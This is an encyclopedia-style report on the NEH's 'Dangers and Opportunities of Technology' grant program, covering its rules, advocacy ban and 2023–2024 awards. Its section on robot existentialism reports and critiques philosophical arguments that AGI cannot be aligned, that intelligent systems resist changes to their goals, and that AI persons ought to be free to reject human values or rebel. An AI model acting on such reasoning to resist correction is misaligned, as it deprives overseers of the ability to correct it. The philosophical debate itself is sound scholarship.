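# The National Endowment for the Humanities grant program "Dangers and Opportunities of Technology"

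## The launch in 2022 and the rules for applicants

Dangers and Opportunities of Technology: Perspectives from the Humanities (DOT) was a US federal grant program that paid humanities scholars to study how technology affects society. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in history, philosophy, literature and related fields, opened the program in the autumn of 2022 and made 36 awards in three rounds between 2023 and 2025. The agency's Office of Digital Humanities (ODH) created and ran the program.

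Congress created NEH in 1965. The agency is one of the country's largest funders of the humanities, according to its profile on the government's grants portal, *National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH)*, and it has panels of outside reviewers judge proposals. Its divisions cover education, public programs, preservation and research. Bruce Cole, then NEH's chairman, set up the Office of Digital Humanities (ODH) in March 2008 and made Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, its director. The office took over a line of small grants for experimental digital projects that NEH had started in 2006, and by its tenth anniversary it had funded 492 projects, as *Humanities* (2018), the agency's magazine, reported.

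"Digital humanities" usually means using computers for humanities research, such as searching millions of old newspaper pages or mapping archival records. Bobley used the term more broadly. *Why the Digital Humanities?* (Bobley, 2008), a talk to NEH's advisory council, included the study of technology's impact among the field's activities, well down a list that began with open access and tool development. NEH likewise describes the office as a funder of both digital methods and people who study digital technology from a humanistic point of view. Research about technology was therefore a minor part of the office's work from the start.

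### Why ODH wanted a separate program

Before DOT, scholars with a critical project on technology applied to Digital Humanities Advancement Grants (DHAG), a program ODH had offered since 2017. In NEH's *Funding research on the impact of digital scholarship and culture* (2021), the office invited DHAG proposals on the history, criticism, ethics or philosophy of technology, including its racial, religious and gender biases. The seven past awards it offered as models covered a narrow range. Most concerned the working lives of academics: podcasts in language classes, careers in digital humanities centers, peer review for online publications. A workshop on 3D printing and a virtual-reality version of the trolley problem came closer to criticism of a technology itself. None of the seven dealt with elections, medicine or the environment.

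NEH's launch post of October 3, *New Dangers and Opportunities of Technology Grant Program* (2022), opened with questions about how social media shapes democratic processes and how rising demand for electricity affects the ancestral lands, customs and cultures of Native communities. ODH called the program "a direct call for research" on technology and culture, including both good and bad effects, and defined "technology" broadly. Scholars could work alone or in teams, and teams could include students and members of community groups such as churches. They could hold conferences, conduct interviews, build prototypes, or write articles and books. Every grantee had to give NEH a white paper, a report on the project that the agency would post in its public database of funded work.

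George Mason University's *Dangers and opportunities of Technology* (2022), a notice to its own faculty, repeats the program's stated, general rationale that technology affects how people work, communicate, learn and take part in politics, with consequences for health, the environment, government and the arts. This explains the subject but hardly why it needed its own competition. NEH's *Updates for the 2023 Digital Humanities Advancement Grants Program* (2022), which ODH posted on September 23, gives a more practical reason. DHAG would temporarily stop supporting projects whose sole aim was to study technology or digital culture and its social effects from a historical, critical or philosophical perspective, because DOT now gave such work a "dedicated funding stream".

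ODH did not spell out what scholars gained from the move, but the rules of the older program make it fairly clear. *Digital Humanities Advancement Grants*, NEH's 2025 notice for DHAG, says that the program supports work that is experimental and adds to the technical infrastructure of the humanities, and that reviewers score proposals on that basis. A history of hospital ventilators would look weak beside a new tool for reading damaged manuscripts. DOT also paid for course releases and for books, whereas in 2021 NEH had told scholars who wanted relief from teaching to write a book to try the Division of Research Programs instead. ODH was now funding some of the same kinds of work as the research division, and some accounts mistakenly credit that division with launching DOT, which was ODH's program from the beginning.

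By March 2025 ODH had explained the difference between its two programs in a list of frequently asked questions, NEH's *Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2025). DHAG is for new computational methods, digital infrastructure such as open-source code, and studies of how digital scholarship works in practice. A DOT project did not have to do any of these things or be innovative, and the technology it studied did not have to be digital. *Grant program announcement* (Brennan 2023), a message to internet researchers from Sheila Brennan, the ODH officer who led the DOT team, welcomed work on technologies "from any time period". The following summer, ODH illustrated its call for proposals, NEH's *Time to Prepare DOT Proposals* (2024), with an 1870 patent drawing of a velocipede.

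According to the same list of questions, applicants did not have to address both dangers and opportunities, despite the program's name. A scholar could propose a study of only one, and NEH would not mark the proposal down for omitting the other.

### Money, time and eligibility

The main source for the rules is the Notice of Funding Opportunity that NEH issued in July 2023 for the second competition. A single researcher could ask for up to $75,000 and a team with two or more directors for up to $150,000. Grantees had up to 24 months to spend the money and did not have to add funds of their own. NEH expected to spend about $1 million at each deadline on 9 to 12 awards. If every winner asked for the maximum, nine awards would mean roughly four teams and five individuals, and twelve would mean one team and eleven individuals, so NEH was evidently not planning to fund mainly large collaborations.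 DHAG was larger, with about $2.2 million on offer in 2025 and single awards of up to $350,000 before matching funds.

The ceilings covered both direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are the project's own expenses, such as salaries, travel and payments to interviewees. Indirect costs are the share of general overhead, for buildings, accounting and administration, that the institution charges to the grant as a percentage of direct costs. For example, if a university charged 40% on all direct costs, a researcher requesting the maximum of $75,000 would have about $53,600 for the project, and the university would receive the other $21,400 or so. A team requesting the maximum of $150,000 would have about $107,100 for its project.

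Universities negotiate several indirect cost rates with the government, and NEH told applicants that the "Research" rate was almost never right for DOT because it is reserved for scientific work. An institution could also charge less than its negotiated rate, or waive indirect costs altogether and leave the researcher in the example with the full $75,000. It could not add indirect costs on top of the award after winning.

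Institutions applied, and NEH made the grant to the institution, not to the scholar. Four kinds were eligible:

- nonprofit organizations with federal tax-exempt status
- accredited public or nonprofit colleges and universities
- state and local governments and their agencies
- federally recognized Native American tribal governments

Individuals, companies and foreign organizations could not apply, so an independent scholar needed a host institution that would take a real part in the work. The host could not serve merely as a fiscal agent that received the money and passed it along, according to *NEH* (2022), a copy of the first notice on the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs.

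The rules for individuals were looser than those for institutions. The project director, who leads the work, did not have to be a US citizen or live in the United States, as long as the applicant institution qualified. Foreign scholars could also join as paid consultants. Degree candidates could work on a project for pay but could not direct or co-direct one. A university could submit several applications at once, but each person could direct or co-direct only one per deadline. NEH set no limit on the number of co-directors but advised applicants to use the title sparingly because it carries formal obligations. Each co-director had to send a letter of commitment. NEH removed any letters of support, in which eminent colleagues praise a project, from applications.

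Most of these rules, including the award ceilings, the two-year limit and the list of eligible institutions, already applied to the first competition, which had a deadline of February 2, 2023. The clearest difference was that the first grants could pay for documentary films and curricular materials, which Brennan (2022) listed in *Dangers & Opportunities of Technology*, the slides for an October 2022 webinar. The July 2023 notice no longer allowed this. The first winners had to start their projects between October 2023 and January 2024. For the next two deadlines, in October 2023 and September 2024, ODH improved its guidance on surveys, interviews and online ethnography and added special encouragement for projects on artificial intelligence, according to the program page, NEH's *Dangers and Opportunities of Technology*.

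### From application to award

Applicants submitted proposals on the government's grants portal, usually through a university's research office. ODH staff answered questions about whether an idea suited the program, but they did not read drafts, though they offered to do so for DHAG applicants.

NEH staff first checked each application for eligibility and completeness. NEH warned that an application would be ineligible if it ran over a page limit, lacked a budget justification, or contained full CVs where the notice called for short biographies.

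The staff then sorted the surviving applications into panels and recruited outside experts to read them. In the first competition these peer reviewers had six weeks to evaluate the proposals before they met. They used four criteria, which Brennan set out for applicants together with the questions behind them:

1. **Intellectual significance and impact for the humanities.** Could the project improve understanding of current social and cultural issues that technology affects? Was there a need for more work on the topic, and would the results reach the intended audiences?
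2. **Quality of the plan.** Were the methods suited to the goals and the timeline realistic? If the project gathered data, would the team handle it ethically?
3. **People.** Did the director and staff have the right background and enough commitment? Would students and early-career staff get credit and mentoring?
4. **Budget.** Was the money reasonable for the work and its expected results, and did it include fair pay for students, interns and staff on short contracts?

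The first criterion is slightly at odds with the welcome for technologies of any period. NEH said throughout that it was "particularly interested" in current issues, and it told reviewers to look for them. A historian of an early technology such as the velocipede could apply, but was probably wise to explain its relevance to the present.

After the panels met, program staff drew up recommendations and senior NEH staff reviewed them. The recommendations then went to the National Council on the Humanities, an advisory body that, according to NEH (2024), meets three times a year. The council considered those for the first competition at its July 2023 meeting, and applicants were due to hear the results in August, six months after the deadline.

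The council only advises the Chair of NEH, who by law has sole authority over awards, according to the DHAG notice, which describes the agency's procedure in more detail than Brennan's slides do. By strong custom, peer review informs the Chair's decision. Applicants can ask to see the reviewers' comments, but they cannot appeal the outcome.

After the Chair has chosen which projects to fund, NEH's Office of Grant Management assesses the risk of giving each institution federal money. It considers the institution's record on earlier grants, its finances and management systems, and whether the budget is sound. The office can ask for a revised budget or attach special conditions, and NEH can decline to issue the award if the institution is too unstable to manage it, even when the proposal is excellent.

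### The ban on advocacy

Applicants could not use DOT grants to develop university courses, and in the first competition they could not spend more than two-thirds of direct costs on equipment and supplies. Brennan told the first applicants that they also could not use the money to promote a particular political, religious or ideological point of view, advocate a particular program of social or political action, support specific policies or legislation, or lobby. Policy studies were also excluded, on the ground that they fall outside the humanities. The same bans appear in the DHAG notice, and in 2024 NEH staff told university audiences that the agency does not support "advocacy or policy work".

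The ban was a delicate matter in DOT because of the topics that ODH suggested for the first competition, which included climate change, racial justice, wealth inequality, disinformation and the ethics of algorithms. Many scholars hold strong views on these subjects, and legislatures are active on them. "Racial justice" is a harder case than the others because the phrase names a goal as well as a field of study, so proposing research under that heading already suggests that something is unjust.

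The program's first notice, in the copy posted by fundsforNGOs, required that a project's goal be "to expand understanding of a particular topic in the humanities" and ruled out political advocacy. This restricted a project's purpose but left its subject open. For example, a historian could use a Dangers and Opportunities of Technology (DOT) grant to trace how police cameras came to a Black neighborhood, interview residents, and publish a book that harshly criticizes the surveillance. The historian could not use the grant to organize residents behind a bill to remove the cameras.

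Projects that fall between those two cases are harder to classify. The legal definition of the humanities under which NEH works includes ethics and jurisprudence, and ethicists reach conclusions about what people ought to do. If the book on police cameras ended with a chapter arguing that cities should remove them, that would be a moral conclusion of a kind philosophers often publish, but it would also, read plainly, be support for a specific public policy. The published bans offer no test for distinguishing the two. Applicants also did not have to balance such a chapter with the benefits of cameras, since NEH accepted projects about dangers alone. The exclusion of policy studies raises a similar problem for work on data privacy, where the moral and regulatory questions are often the same.

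In practice, NEH's staff decided what counted as a forbidden activity. Under the DHAG notice, they may return an application that includes one without sending it to outside experts for review. The list of forbidden activities could also change. ODH had introduced DOT in 2022 by asking what the demand for electricity does to Native lands, but by March 2025 NEH had a longer list for DHAG, which also barred the "promotion of gender ideology" and "environmental justice initiatives or activities".

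## The first round of awards, August 2023

NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (August 2023)* (2023) lists the 16 projects that won the first DOT awards. Ten have one director and six have two or more. The awards total $1,571,903, well above the roughly $1 million NEH expected to spend at each later deadline.

The six teams received 53% of the money. Five of them received almost the full $150,000, and the Arizona State University team received much less. Awards to individuals ranged from $66,329 to the maximum of $75,000.

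| Project director(s) | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michele Friedner, Mara Mills | University of Chicago | Cochlear implants around the world | $149,815 |
| Ariela Tubert, Justin Tiehen | University of Puget Sound | Existentialist philosophy and AI | $147,840 |
| Ronald Sandler, Clare Palmer | Northeastern University | Ethics of conservation biotechnology | $149,851 |
| Jennifer Tucker, Stephen Hargarten | Wesleyan University | Safety mechanisms in US firearms, 1750–2010 | $149,563 |
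| Sarah Florini, Erica O'Neil, Elizabeth Grumbach | Arizona State University | TikTok creators' theories about algorithms | $89,906 |
| Rachel Kuo, Mark Calaguas | University of Illinois | Disinformation in Asian diaspora networks | $149,999 |
| Jennifer Hubbert | Lewis and Clark College | New groups of US gun owners | $74,956 |
| Mihaela Mihailova | San Francisco State University | Deepfakes in contemporary media | $74,879 |
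| Kate McDonald | University of California, Santa Barbara | Rickshaws and railways in Japan | $74,470 |
| Alison Langmead | University of Pittsburgh | Teaching art history with AI | $66,329 |
| Ciruce Movahedi-Lankarani | University of Southern California | Natural gas in Iran, 1935–2005 | $70,625 |
| Bo Ruberg | University of California, Irvine | LGBTQ live streaming | $75,000 |
| Kirsten Ostherr | Rice University | Computational health care, 1960s–2000s | $75,000 |
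| Johannes Himmelreich | Syracuse University | Data science as a moral practice | $73,670 |
| Zachary Irving | University of Virginia | Distraction by digital technology | $75,000 |
| Fernanda Ribeiro Rosa | Virginia Tech | Indigenous internet access in Latin America | $75,000 |

NEH funded historical research despite its stated preference for current issues. Tucker and Hargarten's study begins in 1750, and McDonald received funding for a book about human-powered transport in the age of the train. Her project looks like the hardest of the 16 to justify as a current issue, yet ODH chose it as one of three examples in its awards announcement, which it illustrated with an 1870 print of vehicles in Tokyo. Friedner and Mills proposed to connect an older device to a newer debate by studying the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically, as an early form of the brain-computer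 interface.

Two of the grants concerned guns, a subject on which the ban on advocacy might have been expected to restrict projects. NEH described one as a history of how safety mechanisms developed and how companies marketed them, and the other as an analysis of who buys and owns firearms. NEH did not mention gun laws in either description.

NEH described ten of the 16 projects as work toward a book. Unless it was extended, the last grant period ended in January 2026. Scholarly books often appear years after the research ends, so late 2026 is early to judge the round by its books.

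### The projects on AI, algorithms and data science

Five projects focused on AI, algorithms or data science: those of Tubert and Tiehen, Florini's team, Mihailova, Langmead, and Himmelreich. Together they received $452,624, about 29% of the money. The share would be about 34% if it included Ostherr's history of computing in health care, and higher still if it included the several projects on digital platforms where algorithms determine much of what people see.

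The DOT projects studied AI itself, but ODH also funded scholars who used AI as a tool, through its older program, DHAG. The same announcement included 13 DHAG awards worth about $2.4 million. One went to a New York University team to develop machine-learning methods for processing historical migrant records, and another went to a Vanderbilt University team for AI-assisted surveys of archaeological sites. The Vanderbilt grant was $348,190, about three-quarters of the total for the five DOT projects.

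As of late 2026, publications crediting the grant are not easy to find for the TikTok and deepfake projects, though they may well exist. Tubert and Tiehen have explained their ideas in public more than once.

### Robot existentialism

Tubert and Tiehen, who are married, both teach philosophy at the University of Puget Sound. Since 2022 they have shared a professorship there for work on AI and the humanities, and they were already writing *Robot Existentialism: Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Rationality* when NEH gave them $147,840 to complete it, according to the university's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*. The university's news item called the award a "Collaborative Research Grant", the name of a program in NEH's research division, but NEH lists it under DOT.

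The book starts from an objection to how AI researchers define intelligence. Tiehen told the University of Puget Sound that they often equate it with rationality, so building an intelligent machine means building one that follows the principles of decision theory and statistics. He and Tubert think that approaches focused only on rationality leave out a "non-rational element" that is essential to human intelligence and agency.

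Standard decision theory gives a sense of what might be missing. It tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. Statistics helps with the probabilities, but the values are inputs, and the formula works equally well whatever they are.

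Existentialist philosophers were most interested in cases where the values themselves are in question. Jean-Paul Sartre's best-known example is a student in occupied France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Better estimates of his chances of reaching the army would not settle the matter, because he has yet to decide how much his mother matters compared with the cause. On Sartre's view, he settles it by choosing, and in choosing he makes himself a certain kind of person. "Non-rational" presumably means something like a choice that reason leaves open, as opposed to a mistake in reasoning.

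Even if all of this is true of people, it may not matter for building machines. A chess program can beat every human player without evaluating whether winning is worthwhile. Tiehen's claim is therefore a stronger objection to the goal of reproducing human intelligence than to the goal of building a system that performs well. It is also unclear how far the claim applies to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including much about what to value.

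Tubert and Tiehen draw a more alarming conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. They discussed it on a podcast that first aired on June 27, 2024, according to Metacast's *Existentialist Risk* (2024). The host, Reid Blackman, in *Existentialist Risk*, his summary of the episode, presents an argument that runs roughly as follows:

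1. Technologists want to build AGI and also to align it, which means making its moral values match human ones.
2. Anyone who creates an AGI gives it the intellectual capacity that freedom requires.
3. That freedom includes the freedom to reject the values it was given.
4. Aligning an AGI is therefore impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which many AI safety researchers would reject. They tend to accept what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, a very intelligent system judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, and so will usually resist the change. Tubert and Tiehen's argument requires human-like intelligence to include the ability to reflect on one's goals and abandon them. Whether it does is partly an empirical question about minds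 that nobody has built yet.

The last step also seems to need more support, at least in Blackman's wording. Parents who raise a child to be honest cannot remove the child's freedom to become a liar, but plenty of children stay honest. If an AGI were free in the same way, its makers could not guarantee that it would have good values, but they might still make it very likely. The argument therefore better supports the claim that alignment can never be certain than the claim that it is impossible. That weaker conclusion is still troubling if a single failure could be catastrophic.

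Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, defends a related view on moral grounds. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he argues that if AI systems have a moral standing similar to that of humans, designers should leave them free to reject human values and even to rebel. His main example is Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who is intelligent and content and wants nothing more than to serve the child she belongs to. Schwitzgebel thinks building her would be a grave wrong, because her makers would have created a person without the self-respect to see herself as an equal.

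One objection is that people also choose lives of service. The philosopher Steve Petersen has compared AI servants to a human who, on reflection, is happy to wash dishes for a living. Schwitzgebel answers that the human takes the job because it suits their own interests, which they need not treat as secondary to anyone else's. An AI person that met high standards of safety and alignment would have to put human interests first. He accepts, though, that a misaligned superintelligence might cause human extinction.

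Schwitzgebel's objection to Klara makes most sense if someone could build her. He describes her as having the cognitive capacity to value herself properly but not the emotional capacity. Tubert and Tiehen's argument, as Blackman reports it, rules out that combination in an AGI, since her intellect alone would make her free. If they are right, there is little need for a moral rule against designing perfectly obedient artificial people with general intelligence. But the second step of their argument fails if such a design is coherent, as Schwitzgebel holds.

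The two philosophers have also published several articles together. Ariela Tubert's faculty profile at the University of Puget Sound lists "Value Alignment, Human Enhancement, and Moral Revolutions" (2023), "Existentialist Risk and Value Misalignment" (2024), "Authentic Artificial Love" (2025) and "Superintelligent Zombies" (2026). The articles clearly belong to the same line of thought as the book, but the profile connects the NEH grant only with the book, so this report does not count them as results of the grant. The profile is recent enough to show Tubert's classes for spring 2027, and it still describes *Robot Existentialism* as a book project.

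### Data science as a moral practice

Himmelreich received $73,670 for research and writing on *Good Decisions: Data Science as a Moral Practice*, a co-authored book about the ethics of doing data science, including choices that can look purely technical. The project counted as an individual one because it had a single director.

Suppose, for example, that a bank has a model that estimates each loan applicant's probability of default, p, and must decide how high a p to accept. If the bank considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, it should lend when 4p is less than 1 − p, that is, when p is below 20%. If it gives more weight to the harm a wrongful refusal does to the applicant, and considers the two errors equally bad, it should lend when p is below 50%. With the same data and model, an applicant with a 30% risk of default would get the loan under the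 second policy but not the first, because the second gives more weight to the applicant's losses.

### What TikTok creators know about the algorithm

Florini, O'Neil and Grumbach received $89,906 for an ethnographic study of social media video creators. TikTok's recommendation algorithm largely determines who sees a video, and creators have to work out for themselves which videos it promotes. Researchers call their explanations folk theories. For example, a creator whose videos about disability suddenly lose viewers might conclude that the algorithm suppresses the topic. The team proposed to compare such theories with academic theories of algorithmic governance, which is how platforms use software to steer what people do.

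Two of the three directors, Florini and Grumbach, already had contacts among creators. ASU News' *Professor* (2022) reported that in early 2022 they co-hosted a series of panels on the experience of Black, disabled, fat and queer creators on TikTok. The Online Creators Association, a labor advocacy group, organized the panels, which took place months before DOT existed. The later grant was for research only.

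The project's subtitle refers to "community-based knowledge", and scholars disagree about whether folk theories deserve that name. In *Folk Theory*, Yin Liang argues that creators form these theories after the fact, that the theories are wrong, and that attempts to manipulate the algorithm fail against the platform's authority. For *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, De, Cotter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who make TikTok videos about the algorithm as a mystical or spiritual force, an idea the researchers link to the algorithm's unpredictability.

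Liang's two complaints are independent, however. A guess made after the fact can be correct, and a creator with an accurate theory would still have little power over a company that can change the algorithm at any time. Ethnography is a good way to learn what creators believe, how those beliefs spread and what people do because of them, but it cannot establish by itself whether TikTok suppresses a topic. That would take something like a controlled test, in which similar accounts post matched videos, or access to the company's data.

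### Deepfakes and image generators

Two of the individual grants dealt with synthetic images. Mihailova received $74,879 to study deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that typically show real people doing or saying things they never did. She planned to cover digital art, social activism, museum exhibits, film and television. Her title, *Synthetic Creativity*, suggests an emphasis on creative uses, whereas public discussion of deepfakes mostly concerns fraud, pornography and political deception.

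She proposed to examine how deepfakes look, how people use and circulate them, and their "ontological status," or what kind of thing a deepfake is. Suppose a museum animates a dead painter to greet its visitors. The result resembles a recording, but no camera captured the event. It also resembles animation and an actor's impersonation, and it would be a forgery if the museum hid how it was made. Which comparison one accepts affects what one thinks the museum owes its visitors, and perhaps the painter.

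Langmead's project received $66,329, the smallest of the 16 awards, and was the only one that NEH described mainly in terms of teaching. She planned a series of meetings where college and university teachers would discuss how to use image generators in art history, visual culture and media studies. These programs produce pictures from written descriptions, using patterns learned from very large collections of existing images. The project would also create open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone can use free of charge. NEH stopped funding curricular materials in the next competition.

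## The AI initiative and the second round, 2023 to 2024

When the first applications to DOT were due in February 2023, ChatGPT had been public for two months, and the ethics of algorithms was one of many topics that ODH suggested. The July 2023 funding notice for the second competition specifically encouraged research on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, especially for equity, privacy or civil rights. The New Jersey Institute of Technology listed this first among the year's changes in its description of the program.

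By mid-August, Brennan was telling internet researchers that NEH was launching an agency-wide initiative, Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence. NEH formally announced it on October 30, 2023, the day President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and presented it as a response to that order. The plan was at least two and a half months older, though NEH may have known that an order was coming. The formal launch came too late to have much effect on the second DOT round, because applications were due in October and scholars had mostly written them from the July notice.

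NEH argued that questions about AI's effects on society belong to the humanities, in which it included law, anthropology and media studies. It also cited its founding legislation, which directs the agency to help make Americans "masters of their technology and not its unthinking servants". The agency particularly wanted work on truth, trust and democracy, on safety and security, and on privacy and civil rights.

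### One program among ten

NEH's web page for the initiative, *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, directs scholars to ten grant programs. They are DOT, a new program for research centers, Collaborative Research, Institutes for Advanced Topics in the Digital Humanities, Fellowships, Summer Stipends, Public Scholars, and three programs of faculty awards, one each for historically Black, Hispanic-serving and tribal colleges.

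DOT kept its own budget, rules and competition. Its award ceilings and review criteria were the same for AI projects as for projects on other technologies, such as railways. In slides for a panel of funders, Bobley (2023) listed separate limits and deadlines for DOT and the research centers, and still suggested cryptocurrencies, supply chains and music streaming among the topics for DOT.

NEH's publicity made the relationship between DOT and the AI initiative less clear. In an August 2024 press release, NEH (2024) called DOT "another new grant program" within the initiative, although DOT had begun a year before it. NEH also included all 19 of that year's DOT awards in its account of the initiative, and gave a history of life-support machines as an example.

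The participating programs made grants of very different sizes. In April 2024 NEH gave Nell Haynes, of Saint Mary's College in Indiana, a $6,000 Summer Stipend for ethnographic research on how AI image generators may affect the meaning and value of art. The same month Charlotte Kent, of Montclair State University, received $74,999 through DOT to study a closely related subject. The new research centers received about half a million dollars each. DOT was one of the few suitable options for a scholar who needed more than a summer's support but did not want to found a research center.

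### The research centers

The centers program was the only one of the ten devoted entirely to AI. It offered up to $750,000, five times the maximum for a DOT team, to create a center to study AI's ethical, legal or societal implications. Humanities scholars or humanistic social scientists had to lead each center, and its members were to come from several disciplines, according to Bobley's slides. The title of Boston University's announcement, *Limited Submission Opportunity* (2023), indicates that each university could enter only a limited number of proposals, a restriction DOT did not have.

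According to fundsforNGOs, NEH's Division of Research Programs offered the centers program, which may explain why some accounts also attribute DOT to that division.

In August 2024 NEH awarded $2.72 million to five institutions:

- The University of California, Davis received $499,717 for a center on the democratization of AI, which planned six collaborative projects and a handbook on civil rights.
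- Bard College received $500,000 for a center on Indigenous protocols for developing AI.
- North Carolina State University received $500,000 for work on AI ethics, including self-driving vehicles, language models and care of the elderly.
- The University of Oklahoma received $498,129 to study creativity and authenticity in culture made with AI.
- The University of Richmond received $491,863, plus an offer of $226,602 in matching funds, for a center serving 16 liberal arts colleges.

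In the same release, NEH said it had awarded about $3.7 million for AI-related work since October 2023, and $1.9 million through DOT in April 2024. These totals cannot be added to the $2.72 million, because the $3.7 million covers several programs and so probably includes some of the same grants, and the $1.9 million includes many DOT projects unrelated to AI.

*The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard 2024), a survey for the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that only NEH had openly invited proposals for new centers of "critical AI", meaning research that questions AI as an idea and an industry as well as a technology. Leonard contrasts these centers with the National Science Foundation's AI institutes, which ask how society can use AI well but seldom whether it should use it. One institute explores how policymakers can foster trust in AI systems, and Leonard objects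 that distrust might be the better outcome. The contrast is probably a little too sharp, since a researcher who asks what would justify trust in a system can conclude that nothing would. But a scholar who already suspected that nothing would justify it would have had an easier time applying to NEH. Leonard also found that most of NEH's money for critical AI outside the centers came through DOT.

### The awards of April 2024

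NEH's *Announcing New ODH Awards (April 2024)* (2024) lists 19 DOT awards, 12 to single researchers and 7 to teams. The amounts in NEH's *Grant Awards and Offers, April 2024* (2024) total $1,903,069. In its July notice, NEH had forecast 9 to 12 awards and about $1 million, so it spent nearly twice what it had planned.

| Project director(s) | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Massaro, Darakhshan Mir, Nathan Ryan | Bucknell University | Algorithms in prisons | $149,251 |
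| Cristina Stephany, Mike Karlin, ʻAlohilani Okamura | California State University, Dominguez Hills | New teachers and ChatGPT | $144,151 |
| Edward Kang, Juana Becerra Sandoval | New York University | Machine listening | $149,991 |
| Anna Mae Duane, Stephen Dyson | University of Connecticut | Slavery narratives and AI | $137,974 |
| Julia Ticona, Caitlin Petre | University of Pennsylvania | Creative workers and generative AI | $149,971 |
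| Pablo Lapegna, Johana Kunin | University of Georgia | Agricultural biotechnology | $148,467 |
| Matthew Henry, Theodora Dryer | University of Wyoming | Technology and water stewardship | $149,939 |
| Kathleen Vogel | Arizona State University | AI in US intelligence | $74,928 |
| Peter Asaro | New School | AI-powered manipulation | $74,991 |
| Charlotte Kent | Montclair State University | Artists and generative AI | $74,999 |
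| James Garrison | Baldwin Wallace University | Awareness of being a source of data | $74,850 |
| Jordan Branch | Claremont McKenna College | Digital technology, war and the state | $74,648 |
| Jinsook Kim | Emory University | Online misogyny and feminism in South Korea | $75,000 |
| Zachary Schrag | George Mason University | The Dulles Corridor Metrorail | $74,999 |
| Courtney Wittekind | Purdue University | Online fundraising for Myanmar's resistance | $74,462 |
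| Raquel Velho | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | The Arecibo Observatory and its neighbors | $74,347 |
| Arafaat Valiani | University of Oregon | Precision medicine and health disparities | $74,880 |
| Christine Wenc | University of Wisconsin, Madison | Life-support technology and death | $75,000 |
| Adam Diller | University of Wisconsin, Oshkosh | Google's first data center | $50,221 |

Eight of these projects center on AI or algorithms: the first five in the table and those of Vogel, Asaro and Kent. They received $956,256, about half the money, compared with 29% in the first round. The whole increase came from teams. AI projects received five of the seven team awards, up from two of six, and three of the twelve awards to single researchers, compared with three of ten the year before. Interest in AI was rising everywhere after ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the change NEH's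 encouragement caused without figures on who applied.

Diller's history of Google's data center in The Dalles, Oregon, and Henry and Dryer's broader work on technology and water also relate to the physical effects of computing.

### From intelligence analysis to machine listening

Vogel planned a book and articles on the social implications of AI in the US national security community. For example, an analyst might rely on a model's summary of thousands of intercepted messages. If the summary leaves out the only important one, it is unclear whether the analyst, the agency or the software's maker is responsible.

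Asaro's book, for general readers, deals with AI systems that manipulate and deceive. Deception gives someone a false belief, but a message can manipulate while being entirely true, so checking facts would catch only the deception. For instance, a chatbot could detect that a user is lonely and pick that moment to mention a dating service.

Kent proposed to interview internationally known artists about agency in art made with generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. An artist who types a description and picks one of two hundred results has clearly contributed to the picture, but it is not obvious how much. Kent planned to use the interviews in articles and a book.

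Stephany, Karlin and Okamura chose an ethnographic study to learn how beginning teachers in Los Angeles and Hawaiʻi understand ChatGPT's influence in multicultural, multilingual classrooms.

Kang and Becerra Sandoval's project was about machine listening, the automated analysis of sound, such as transcribing speech or identifying a speaker by voice. They planned case studies of its history, economics and politics, along with a public speaker series and a special journal issue.

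In December 2024, Leonard looked for results from most of the AI projects. Asaro's book had not yet come out, Vogel had published on related subjects without crediting NEH, and none of the planned work by Stephany's or Kang's team was online. This is weak evidence about any of the projects, because the grants had begun only three to six months earlier and some projects may have published since. First-round projects had produced more, including a guide to running similar workshops, a bibliography and teaching modules from Langmead's project. Leonard also attributes two of Tubert and Tiehen's articles to their grant, though Tubert's faculty profile does not link them to it.

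Leonard complains that projects across the field announce events but rarely report what happened at them, which makes the projects look like "big plans with little follow-through". Three of the 2024 teams have left enough of a public record to examine in more detail.

### Creative workers and the jobs that train them

Ticona and Petre, both sociologists, took their idea from the 2023 Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes, whose main demands included limits on AI. Manufacturing unions have long resisted new machines. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Julia Ticona Awarded National Endowment for the Humanities Grant to Study Generative AI*, the two wanted to know how cultural workers, a very different group, imagined AI and pushed back against it. They planned two years of interviews about how AI tools affect these workers' view of their work and its social status.

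The first results appeared in *The Starving Artist vs. A.I.*, a New York Times essay by Petre and Ticona that the Institute for Public Knowledge at New York University dates to December 16, 2025. Petre and Ticona drew on a year of conversations with authors, screenwriters, voice actors, visual artists, labor leaders, lawyers and technologists, and concluded that AI endangers people's ability to earn a living from creative work rather than human creativity itself.

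The workers interviewed mostly did not care whether AI can make art as good as a human's, a common question in public debate. They felt that if it can, it is because it stole from them. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator, described seeing AI produce images in her style as "a gut punch", because companies were trading on a reputation she had spent decades building.

In the essay's best argument, Petre and Ticona say that the median and top performers in a field are often the same people at different ages. A middling writer of 25 may be great at 45, after twenty years of practice, and routine jobs pay for much of that practice. Ortiz, who comes from a lower-middle-class background in Puerto Rico, began by coloring comics and making art for video games. She says she could not have lived as an artist without jobs that many people today cannot find. The argument responds to a common reassurance that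 AI will not match the best human work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that AI will replace the "median human" in most fields but not the top performers. Amit Gupta, co-founder of the writing tool Sudowrite, expects AI to reach 80 or 90% of the quality of human writing, with readers still able to tell the difference.

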